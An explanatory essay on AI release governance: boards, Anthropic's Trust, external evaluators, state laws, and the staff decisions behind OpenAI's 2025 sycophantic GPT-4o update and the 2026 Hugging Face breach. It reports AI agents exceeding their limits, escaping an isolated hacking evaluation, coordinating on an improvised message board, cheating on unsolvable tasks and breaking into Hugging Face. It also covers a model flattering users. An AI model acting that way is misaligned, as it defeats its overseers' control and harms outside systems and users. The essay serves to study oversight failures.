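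This power has limits. A large enough majority of stockholders can change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. Anthropic's general counsel, Brian Israel, pointed out in 2024 that directors elected by the Trust also owe duties to the stockholders, and he was confident that the events of November 2023 at OpenAI could not happen at Anthropic. Critics took this as an admission that the Trust's directors could not dismiss a chief executive if it would cost investors a lot of money. That probably goes too far, because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation. Its directors may weigh the public interest against profit, and a court would probably respect their judgment if they had reached it carefully.

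Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, the Trust also shares a veto with the board over Risk Reports that rely heavily on comparison with competitors. For example, Anthropic might find that its new model could help people make a biological weapon, but that two other companies already sell models that are nearly as helpful. It could then argue that the absolute risk is high but its own release adds little, which it calls a marginal risk analysis. Anthropic must then set out how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how much this comparison affected its assessment, what benefits it expects from going ahead, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

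The veto is limited in two ways. First, the policy does not specify who decides whether the comparison played a major role. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would probably decide, since they receive the draft first. Second, the approval rule refers only to Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months and not with each new model. When it releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish an analysis of that model's risks, but the rule does not mention those analyses.

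The Trust must also approve Anthropic's choice of external reviewers, who check the company's reasoning and must not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal relationships with anyone there. It can request a review of any Risk Report. A review is compulsory when a report covers a model that can automate AI research and leaves out information that a safety researcher would need to judge the risk. The Trust can decide on its own that a report leaves out such information, even if the chief executive disagrees.

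The reviewers may publish their criticisms, but these can arrive too late to affect a decision. Anthropic sends the reviewers the report within a week of sending it to the board and the Trust, then asks for comments within 30 days, so the trustees could vote before reading their comments. Anthropic is working towards having reviewers finish first, and describes the practice as an experiment.

### Outside researchers at OpenAI

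OpenAI also lets outside researchers examine its models, and in 2026 it gave some of them much better access. In June, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI supplied a version without the usual safeguards and let METR read the model's raw reasoning. But METR worked under a confidentiality agreement and needed approval from OpenAI's communications and legal team to publish its post about the results. A company with this power could remove an unwelcome finding.

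OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November 2026, announced a closer arrangement with four organisations. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce test AI models, and Goodfire studies how models work internally. Depending on the assessment, the organisations can see unfinished models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and can talk to the engineers responsible.

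METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's monitors missed in the company's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Six people from Apollo Research will work inside OpenAI for four months to test whether models try to undermine the company's control over them (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI's alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

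Apollo Research's publication terms with OpenAI are better than METR's were in June. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain publicly how the removals affect its conclusions. It has less freedom to publish what employees tell its assessors. It cannot publish anything based on those conversations unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though it can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

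Altman had pledged on 12 September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed, though he welcomed the work and thought the four organisations were good choices. He had doubts about Goodfire's role, which looked to him like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

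Assessors of this kind influence a release through what they find and publish. They have no vote on it, but their findings could make a veto more effective. If Apollo found that a model had tried to disable its monitors, Kolter's committee would have a reason to delay the release that did not depend on management's account.

### Auditors, regulators and the companies they deal with

OpenAI presented its embedded assessments as a way to meet its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026. Reuters (2026) reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later. The commitments are voluntary,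 and it is too early to know what an auditor could do if a company ignored the auditor's findings.

State laws impose duties that companies cannot drop at will. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028 it will require an annual independent audit, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster (2026) in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

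None of these three laws requires a company to get a regulator's permission before a release. They work mainly by making a company state its rules publicly and exposing it to penalties afterwards. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a company that would lose far more by delaying a launch, but the publicity might, especially if its investors or customers were already nervous.

"OpenAI" is a group of legal entities, so regulators also have to deal with a particular one. OpenAI divides the responsibility in its Frontier Governance Framework, which it wrote for California and the EU. It is also accountable to the attorneys general under its agreements with them.

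| Legal entity | Whom it answers to | What it answers for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI OpCo LLC | California, under SB 53 | Compliance with the state's frontier AI law |
| OpenAI Ireland Limited | The EU's AI Office | Compliance with the EU Code of Practice; its directors oversee severe risks for EU purposes |
| The OpenAI Foundation and the public benefit corporation | The attorneys general of California and Delaware | The commitments made in the restructuring, including the SSC's powers |

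The entity that answers to a regulator need not be the one that makes the decision. The directors of the Irish company oversee risk for the EU, but the chief executive or a delegate still decides on deployments under Appendix B.

OpenAI's legally enforceable promises are also weaker than its voluntary ones. Not For Private Gain points out that OpenAI faces penalties under SB 53 if it breaks the Frontier Governance Framework, and calls that document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. The newer document lacks the Preparedness Framework's requirement to halt development at the Critical level. OpenAI would reply that it wrote the newer document to meet legal minimums and still uses the older one to go beyond them. That is a fair description, but it means that the promise to stop depends on OpenAI and its own overseers, not on California. The SSC sees material changes to the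 Frontier Governance Framework "for oversight", which is less than a clear right to approve them.

### How independent are the overseers?

When Not For Private Gain published its review in September 2026, all of the nonprofit's directors except Kolter were also directors of the corporation they are supposed to control. Two directors who joined both boards that summer, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant customers of OpenAI. The nonprofit owns a stake in the corporation worth nearly $200 billion, so a decision that hurt the business would also leave less money for the nonprofit's charitable work.

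Defenders can reply that Altman is the only director who works for the company, and that all the directors must ignore the stockholders' interests when making safety decisions. The agreements also required OpenAI to find, by late October 2026, a second director who would sit only on the nonprofit's board, and Christiano appears to fill that place. These are real protections, but a rule about what directors may consider is hard to enforce, because a director who is worried about revenue can argue on other grounds and nobody else can see the real reason.

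The committee's resources are another weakness. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that it had any staff of its own. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the corporation "does AI research and ensures safety", and described the nonprofit as a grantmaking organisation. The corporation must supply the nonprofit with the people and resources it reasonably needs, but the agreement covering this is not public.

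A committee can be useful without running its own tests if it reads other people's results, notices what is missing and declines to approve a release until somebody supplies it. Kolter described the committee doing something similar. His expertise and Christiano's probably help more than a large staff would help directors who did not understand the results. But new models are arriving quickly, and four or five part-time members have limited time to ask questions about each one.

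Even expert members depend on what management tells them. When the board made the committee independent in 2024, OpenAI arranged for company leaders to brief it on the safety tests for major releases. The committee also meets regularly with members of the safety and security teams, and Kolter can attend the corporation's board meetings, so the chief executive is not its only source. That is an improvement on November 2022, when directors learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. But managers cannot report problems they have not noticed, and OpenAI took about a week to realise that its own agents had broken into Hugging Face. It is not known whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures to contain those agents.

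Secrecy makes all these doubts harder to resolve. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the committee its right of approval, or defined which decisions count as "safety and security". Without Musk's lawsuit, the public might still not know that the committee had ever delayed a model. There is a case for some confidentiality, since employees may speak more freely to a committee that does not publish its minutes, and a detailed account of a dangerous flaw could help attackers. But neither reason explains why OpenAI could not publish the number and length of delays each year. The agreements require the corporation to report annually on its progress towards the mission, and Not For Private Gain has asked it to state in those reports when and how the committee used its powers.

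### Whether an overseer has ever won

The disagreement with people who think the chief executive decides comes down to whether an overseer has ever stopped a release that the chief executive still wanted. No such case is publicly known at OpenAI or Anthropic.

The two formal delays come closest to supporting this view. The committee did change management's plans, since it would have had no reason to ask for a delay unless somebody had planned to launch sooner. But Altman may have agreed with its members as soon as he heard their concerns. He may instead have disagreed and given way because he knew they could halt the release anyway, which would mean the committee had real authority over the release. Or the committee may have asked only for delays that it expected him to accept, in which case he had that authority. Kolter's statement that nobody pushed back is consistent with all three possibilities.

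Documents could settle whether boards and outside overseers can stop a release. At OpenAI, the most useful would be a dated recommendation from management to launch, followed by the committee's refusal and a later launch date. An email in which Altman objected to the refusal would strengthen the case. At Anthropic, the equivalent would be a Risk Report that the chief executive approved but the Trust sent back. Amodei's pause in November 2026 does not test this, because he supported it.

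Altman's return to OpenAI in 2023 suggests that a board would lose a direct confrontation with him, but refusing to release one model would be a much smaller conflict. Employees who threatened to leave when the board dismissed him might not do so over a two-month delay to a launch, and some would probably agree with the delay. A committee might therefore be able to stop a release even if it could not remove the person who wanted it.

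## The view that teams and technical staff settle most outcomes

Altman and Kolter judge a release largely by what other people tell them about it. Before they see anything, someone has chosen the tests, decided when to stop testing and written a summary. People who think technical staff settle most outcomes accept that a chief executive can reject a recommendation and a committee can halt a launch. But they argue that staff have usually narrowed the choice to one option that any sensible person would approve before it reaches either, and that many decisions with serious consequences never go up the hierarchy.

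### Control and information

The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole set out the theory behind this view in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). They imagine a boss and a subordinate who must choose among several projects. Some would be disastrous, and nobody can tell which without investigating, so an uninformed person would rather do nothing than pick one at random. By investigating, the boss learns the truth with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*.

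The boss has the formal right to decide and, when informed about the projects, picks the one that suits the boss best. If only the subordinate is informed, the subordinate proposes the project they prefer, and the boss accepts it because it is better than no project. The subordinate's choice therefore prevails with probability (1 − *E*)*e*, where *E* is the probability that the boss is informed and *e* is the probability that the subordinate is.

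Suppose a busy chief executive has all the formal authority over decisions about a new model. The chief executive has a 20% chance of independently understanding the model's risks, and the team that tested it has a 90% chance. The chief executive then decides from personal knowledge 20% of the time, and the team gets its way 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). In the remaining 8% of cases, nobody knows enough to act.

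A boss could spend time learning more, but subordinates who expect to be overruled have less reason to investigate. A boss who wants well-informed staff may therefore do better to leave them alone. Aghion and Tirole also found that subordinates gain real authority when the boss is overloaded or the decision is urgent. Both conditions are common in an AI company shortly before a launch.

The argument depends on the boss and the subordinate wanting roughly similar things. The boss accepts the subordinate's proposal only because it serves the boss well enough. An executive who came to think that safety staff exaggerated every danger would start to ignore them or look for information elsewhere.

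In an AI company, much of this power belongs to the people who design the tests. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that when OpenAI advertised for a head of preparedness in December 2025, the duties included developing threat models, running capability evaluations and setting risk thresholds. Formally, the Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models and the chief executive accepts the residual risk. But if a tester spends one day on a model and misses a dangerous ability that would have appeared after a week, neither the group nor the chief executive can know. Whoever sets the testing deadline limits what anyone in the company can learn, and whoever writes the summary decides how much of that the chief executive reads.

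Aghion and Tirole assume that nothing happens when nobody is informed, which fits these companies badly. Once a company has fixed a launch date, the launch goes ahead unless somebody produces a reason to stop it, so a lack of information makes release more likely. Whoever decides what happens by default has a kind of power that the theory leaves out.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that made it more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to please users at the expense of accuracy or their own good. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later and published its explanation a few days after that, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

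Engineers had settled much of the outcome during training. They train a model by rating its answers with several reward signals, and the weight they give each signal affects how the model behaves. For this update they added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and made other changes such as improving the chatbot's use of its memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when staff tested it alone, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. This could happen without anyone wanting a flattering chatbot, and an executive would have had little reason to ask about the weights.

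OpenAI then tried the update on a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares how people respond to two versions of a product. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. None of these measures could show whether an answer had helped someone or merely pleased them. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, reports that staff had narrowed many candidates to a handful and that a version they called HH performed best in the A/B tests. Four employees said that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

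Before each launch, experienced model designers at OpenAI also talk to the new model, which staff call a "vibe check". The two accounts differ on what these testers noticed. According to OpenAI, some said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that the Model Behavior team, responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

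Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion was never included in the formal test results. Anyone who read only the results would then have known less than the testers. The employees were anonymous, but there were three of them, and OpenAI has an interest in the vaguer account because it makes the warning sound weaker. The company acknowledges that staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while.

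Neither account identifies the person who approved the launch. OpenAI wrote that "we" decided to launch because of positive signals from users. The company had expected the update to be fairly subtle. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, oversaw the update, and Altman announced it on X, praising its improved personality. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had published the Preparedness Framework, which gives final decisions to the chief executive or a delegate, but it covers only severe harm.

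The episode supports the view that teams decide, but the people who chose to launch overruled the expert testers, who probably understood the model best. They gave more weight to usage figures than to the testers' impressions. The people who had earlier decided to measure how often users came back had more influence on the outcome, as did those who had not made a sycophancy test part of the launch process, though Anthropic had developed one in 2022. Turley told the New York Times that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023, and that this was controversial among colleagues who did not see why usage mattered.

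OpenAI then changed its process, promising to treat problems such as deception and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests and, for some launches, to let volunteers try a model early. This should give expert testers more influence, although someone else still has to decide whether their worries are serious enough to stop a launch.

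The withdrawal was also a compromise. OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March, to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. Altman soon complained that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI introduced a less flattering default model in August, with GPT-5.

### How long the testers get

Critics' best-known example of rushed testing is OpenAI's launch of the original GPT-4o in May 2024. The Washington Post reported that July that OpenAI had squeezed the model's safety tests into one week to meet the launch date. The company had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that staff and outside groups were getting days for tests that had once taken months. One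 person who had tested GPT-4 said that people had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months.

Practice in 2026 is more mixed, but outside testers still depend on a launch date they don't set. OpenAI spent nearly four weeks deciding whether Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, yet the UK AI Security Institute did not have time to finish its own tests. The outside researchers who began working inside OpenAI in November have weeks or months for some of their projects, but the projects mostly examine the company's monitoring and alignment methods and are not final checks before a particular launch.

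### Before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI has not reported that Altman or the board took part in the decisions that led up to the Hugging Face breach. Most of those decisions look like routine ones made by the people on duty.

Staff were running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit software flaws on its own. They ran it in an isolated environment with some safeguards switched off to learn the models' full capabilities. AI agents, which are copies of a model working through tasks, escaped that environment and broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026. The model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that nobody planned to launch, so a launch review would not have helped.

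OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) contains most of what the public knows about the decisions that staff made.

| Date | What people at OpenAI saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The significance of this did not reach the leaders who handled the incident in July |
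| 27 June | Responders traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required |
| 5–6 July | After an outage, responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of an internal software service | They took the service offline, revoked credentials and blocked the weaknesses they knew about |
| 7 July | The repairs were in place | OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations |
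| 17 July | Hugging Face had announced a break-in the day before | OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the break-in had affected its data |
| 19–20 July | A new alert led responders to stolen Hugging Face credentials | They stopped the evaluations and told Hugging Face |

By OpenAI's account, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know about the message board on 5 July. The on-call staff who investigated the alert on 27 June knew about it, but the information went no further. The leaders could presumably have kept the evaluations closed, but they lacked the facts that would have given them a reason to.

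The advice of 27 June may have seemed sensible at the time. The agents were taking a hacking test, so a responder could easily have regarded some probing of the network as part of the exercise. OpenAI has not published the responders' reasoning, or how many similar alerts had turned out to be harmless. A team that stopped an evaluation at every alert would finish very few, so it is hard to judge how careless the advice was without knowing how common harmless alerts were.

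OpenAI also has not disclosed who approved the restart on 7 July. The July responders found a security fault and repaired it. An alignment specialist who saw the same evidence might have worried more that the agents had been cooperating against instructions, which no software repair would fix. OpenAI later acknowledged that such behaviour does not always fit the usual categories of safety or security incident.

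Someone had also decided earlier where to use OpenAI's monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not these evaluations. OpenAI estimates that its late-August monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. It had studied the incident closely by then, so its July monitors might not have done as well.

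The choice of tasks also mattered, because the people who kept very hard ones in ExploitGym unintentionally gave very persistent agents a strong reason to cheat. None of OpenAI's models had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and some of these may have had no solution. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. Including very hard tasks is reasonable, since an easy test soon stops distinguishing between good models.

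The public depends almost entirely on OpenAI for information about what its staff knew and decided. The most detailed outside review, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), is good evidence of what the agents did but covers little of this. Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents during training, OpenAI's own investigation or its planned remedies. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) noted that OpenAI had asked them to look only at events between 7 and 13 July.

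Not For Private Gain argues that OpenAI's disclosures strongly suggest the hack was foreseeable and avoidable. It stresses that employees made safety decisions at every step, and it quotes one who admitted that "related incidents have been happening for a while". It is not known whether the board's safety committee had any role. OpenAI partly agrees. In a blog post about the incident on 26 August, it wrote that some early signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, which comes close to admitting fault. In a technical report published the same day, it wrote only that they "could have".

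OpenAI has promised clearer rules on who can pause an activity, isolate a system or approve a restart, which suggests that not everyone understood who had these powers in June. People on call may therefore have ended up with real authority over a dangerous experiment partly because no one had clearly assigned formal authority to anybody else.

### The dispute over the Preparedness team

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, which the company denies. That would have been only days after OpenAI disclosed the incident. OpenAI had announced the team, led by Aleksander Madry, in *Frontier risk and preparedness*. The team's broad task was to help answer how dangerous frontier AI could be in the wrong hands, how to evaluate and guard against its dangerous abilities, and what thieves might do with a stolen model.

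The newspaper and the company agree that separate senior people now lead the work on different risks. They disagree mostly over whether a team whose work is divided this way still exists. According to TNW, the important change was that no single team had a view of all the risks any more.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, defended the restructuring as "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. One source described "a bubbling sense of anxiety" among some employees that the company was not focused enough. The team's former head, Dylan Scandinaro, had joined from Anthropic only in February. 凤凰网's *筹备IPO之际，消息称OpenAI已解散旗下风险防范团队* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Financial Times report, reported that he would now study the effects of AI that improves itself. Axios'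 *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) also listed the departures of Johannes Heidecke, the previous head of safety systems, and Sandhini Agarwal, who had led AI safety teams.

If control belongs to those who have the information, dividing the team has mixed effects. A cybersecurity specialist who sits with the engineers will hear about problems sooner and can influence a model while it is still easy to change. But a specialist in one subject is less likely to notice a danger that spans several subjects, such as the Hugging Face incident, which was both a security failure and a sign of what the models were inclined to do. Keeping a single team doesn't guarantee that warnings reach the right people either, since they failed to in May and June, when the Preparedness team still existed.

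### Normalization of deviance

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The cause was a leak through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber rings were supposed to form a seal. Engineers at NASA and at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had known for years that hot gas sometimes damaged the rings.

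The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the records and concluded in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) that the people involved mostly followed the rules, and that each decision seemed reasonable in the light of the one before it. Vaughan found that engineers first treated damage to the rings as an anomaly, since the design did not allow for any. They investigated, found an explanation, and concluded that the joint still had a margin of safety. The shuttle flew and came back. When worse damage appeared, they went through the same steps, each time accepting a little more. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance". She rejected the usual explanation that managers under pressure to keep to the schedule had knowingly taken a reckless gamble.

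Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which the division of labour in a large organisation keeps people from seeing what their colleagues know, even when nobody is hiding anything. The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying in such cold, but they could not prove their case with the numbers that NASA's managers were used to demanding. Thiokol's managers then reversed the advice.

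Vaughan's account of that night matches the GPT-4o launch quite closely. Experienced people felt that something was wrong but could not express it as a measurement, while the figures the organisation trusted looked good. The stakes were very different, and OpenAI could withdraw its product within days.

Normalization is a less certain fit for the Hugging Face incident. It requires a group that sees a problem repeatedly and gradually comes to accept it, but the leaders who handled the outage in July apparently had not known about the observation in May. Structural secrecy describes their position better. The sequence also lasted only about ten weeks, whereas the shuttle engineers had tolerated damaged rings for more than four years.

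The advice of 27 June is more like the decisions that Vaughan studied, because the responders had seen the strange behaviour and judged that the test could continue. The remark that related incidents had been happening for a while supports the comparison, as does OpenAI's description of cheating on tasks as a common problem in training and evaluations, which its researchers try to detect and patch. A responder who sees agents cheat every week will probably find one more case unremarkable. But to prove that staff had normalized such behaviour, an investigator would need a series of internal records showing the same people accepting more serious behaviour each time. Vaughan had NASA's paperwork for each flight, but OpenAI has published nothing comparable.

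### Who sets the conditions

People who think the chief executive decides can reasonably reply that staff make their choices under deadlines, budgets and reporting lines that leaders have set. If a tester has only a week to test a model, a leader probably chose the launch date. The on-call responders of 27 June had no monitors on the evaluation partly because the company had concentrated its monitoring elsewhere. Brockman's defence of the restructuring suggests that top executives, not the safety researchers, decided who would report to whom.

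Both theories that seem to favour the staff are compatible with this reply. In Aghion and Tirole's account, a boss can choose to be overloaded by taking on more subordinates than anyone could supervise closely. An executive who arranges not to know the details has made a decision, even if someone else makes all the later ones. Vaughan traced much of the pressure on the shuttle's engineers to NASA's top administrators, Congress and the White House, who had promised frequent flights without funding them adequately.

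Leaders also have their own sources of information. In March 2025, a month before the GPT-4o update, Altman and other executives received emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as no human ever had. Altman forwarded the messages to a few lieutenants and asked them to investigate. He knew that something odd was happening, though perhaps not how widespread it was. In October, after OpenAI had publicly concluded that usage figures had misled it, Turley declared a "Code Orange" over competition. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year. A team with that target has reason to prefer the version that people come back to, even if nobody orders it to and whatever its members are paid.

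Conditions such as competitive pressure rarely dictate a single outcome. Everyone who worked on GPT-4o faced the same competitive pressure, and the Model Behavior team still objected. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra after it scored poorly on alignment tests, even though this was the eve of its developer conference and the pressure to launch must have been intense. Whoever made the final decision would probably have launched the model if the tests had been less rigorous.

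One way to divide the responsibility is to ask what other people would have done in the same job. If almost any competent responder would have let the evaluation continue on 27 June with the same instructions and tools, then the outcome depended mainly on the people at OpenAI who provided them. If half would have stopped it, the individual's judgment mattered a great deal. The published evidence does not show which is true, but OpenAI's response suggests that its rules were a large part of the problem. Under the 30-minute rule for the most severe alerts, staff now need a good reason to continue an experiment, whereas before the incident they seem to have needed a good reason to stop one.

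OpenAI's leaders could have adopted that rule in May without knowing anything about a message board. Now that they have it, the people on call overnight have to decide whether an alarm is false, usually before anyone senior is awake.

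## Why employees and the company want different things

OpenAI's leaders can order on-call staff to pause an experiment unless they establish that an alarm is false, but the leaders cannot watch how carefully each person checks. A responder who has dealt with ten false alarms that week may expect this one to be false too and stop looking early. Even an honest responder may do this, because pausing the experiment means trouble with colleagues in the morning, while most of the harm from a missed breach would fall on other people.

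Economists call this the principal-agent problem. The principal wants something done, the agent does it, and the principal cannot fully observe how. The best-known treatment is Michael Jensen and William Meckling's *Theory of the Firm* (1976), which starts with an owner who runs a business alone. If the owner spends $1,000 of the company's money on a nicer office, the owner bears the whole cost. If the owner first sells 90% of the shares but stays on as manager, the same office costs the manager only $100, because the other shareholders pay $900. The manager will therefore buy some comforts that are worth less to the manager than they cost the company.

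Shareholders can pay auditors to monitor the manager, and the manager can offer guarantees, such as a contract that limits spending. Both cost money, so at some point it is cheaper to accept the remaining loss. Jensen and Meckling defined agency costs as the sum of spending on monitoring, spending on guarantees and the remaining loss.

An AI company contains a chain of these relationships. Engineers act for executives, who act for directors, who act for the shareholders and, at OpenAI and Anthropic, also for a stated public purpose. People who talk about what such a company wants usually mean the priorities its leaders set through plans, budgets and deadlines. But an employee who resists those priorities may still be serving the company's purpose. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety questions, so a researcher who delays a launch may be a more faithful agent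 than an executive who wants to launch on schedule.

### An engineer with two tasks

Jensen and Meckling's manager is tempted by private comforts. An employee who works hard on the wrong part of the job is harder to notice. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed this problem in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In one simple case, a worker has two tasks that are equally tiring per hour. The worker spends each hour on whichever task pays more for it, so the employer gets effort on both only if an extra hour pays the same on either task.

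Let an engineer spend *t*₁ hours on a launch and *t*₂ hours on safety testing, for rewards of *w*₁ and *w*₂ an hour. The cost of this effort to the engineer, *C*, depends only on the total hours. The engineer chooses the hours that maximise

*w*₁*t*₁ + *w*₂*t*₂ − *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂)

If *w*₁ is larger than *w*₂, moving an hour from testing to the launch raises the engineer's reward and leaves the cost unchanged. The engineer will keep moving hours until *t*₂ is zero.

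Suppose the engineer works 50 hours a week. Each hour on the launch is worth $200 to the company. The first 20 hours of testing are worth $300 each because they find the serious flaws, and any further testing is worth nothing. The company wants the engineer to spend 20 hours on testing and 30 on the launch, for a total value of $12,000.

Launch work is easy to measure, because a feature either ships on time or doesn't. An hour of it raises the engineer's expected bonus by $100. Testing is harder to judge. If the engineer reports no serious flaws, the manager can't easily tell whether the search was thorough or lazy, so an hour of testing raises the expected bonus by only $20. The engineer gains $80 in expected bonus for every hour moved from testing to the launch, so the engineer does no testing.

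| How the company pays | Hours of testing | Hours on the launch | Value of the week's work, before pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bonus mainly for launches | 0 | 50 | $10,000 |
| An equal bonus for both tasks | 20 | 30 | $12,000 |
| A salary and no bonus | 20 | 25 | $11,000 |

The equal bonus works best, but the company can offer it only if it can measure good testing. If the company counts completed tests instead, the engineer will run a lot of easy ones. With only a salary, the engineer has no financial reason to prefer either task and may divide the week as asked. In the table, the salaried engineer is assumed to work five hours less because nothing rewards the extra effort. The company still does better than with the launch bonus, and would as long as the engineer worked at least 40 hours a week.

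Holmström and Milgrom concluded that when an important task is hard to measure, an employer may do best to offer only weak rewards for the task it can measure. This helps explain why so many people earn fixed salaries. The employer can also split the job, so that one person earns bonuses for launches and another earns a salary for testing.

A separate safety team is an example of this kind of split, but OpenAI has been moving away from it. In 2026 it put safety under Mia Glaese, a vice-president who is also responsible for research. It had disbanded its Mission Alignment team that February, after 16 months, according to The Next Web. Closer contact with researchers may have benefits, but the theory predicts that testing will suffer if OpenAI judges a combined team mainly by how quickly it produces better models. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, acknowledged in a memo about the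 change that release cycles had "come down greatly".

### Shares and silence

The usual remedy for the principal-agent problem is to give employees shares, so that they lose money when the owners do. This makes them better agents of the shareholders, but not of anyone else. An employee with $2 million in shares loses $100,000 if a delayed launch lowers the share price by 5%. If the company launches on time and the model helps someone attack a hospital, the employee loses money only as far as investors blame the company.

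In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. A stock market listing makes shares easier to sell, and can leave an employee's wealth dependent on what investors think over a few months. Anthropic had already gone public by late November 2026. OpenAI was preparing to go public too, and described staff cuts as part of "streamlining" before the listing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026). Altman had told employees to spend less time on "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT.

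None of this proves that any employee has hidden a test result to protect the share price. Shares can also encourage caution, since a serious accident could wipe out their value. That incentive is stronger for someone who expects to hold the shares for years than for someone who plans to sell soon after the listing.

In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that OpenAI asked departing employees to sign a promise never to criticise the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also barred anyone who signed it from revealing that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign, although he believed this would cost him most of his family's wealth.

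Altman replied that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's earned shares, that he had not known about the provision and that he was embarrassed by it. Piper then published company documents from 2023, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad powers over former employees' shares. His signature proves that he formally approved the documents, but not that he had read the relevant clauses. Within days OpenAI released most former employees from the promise and committed not to cancel their shares.

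OpenAI may never have used the power, but a threat can work without being carried out. Employees who expected to sign such an agreement also had a reason to be careful before they left, since a public quarrel could put years of earnings at risk.

### Promotions, rivals and deadlines

There is less public evidence about promotions at AI companies than about shares. Michael Lynch, a former Google software engineer, described the general problem in *Why I Quit Google to Work for Myself* (2018). He had repaired an unreliable data system and added tests, but the available figures made his work look harmful because he had found bugs that nobody had counted before. A promotion committee that knew him only from his paperwork turned him down, and he began to choose projects by how they would look to the next committee. This is the experience of one engineer who was not in AI research, but a safety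 tester who finds more flaws than a predecessor could face the same problem.

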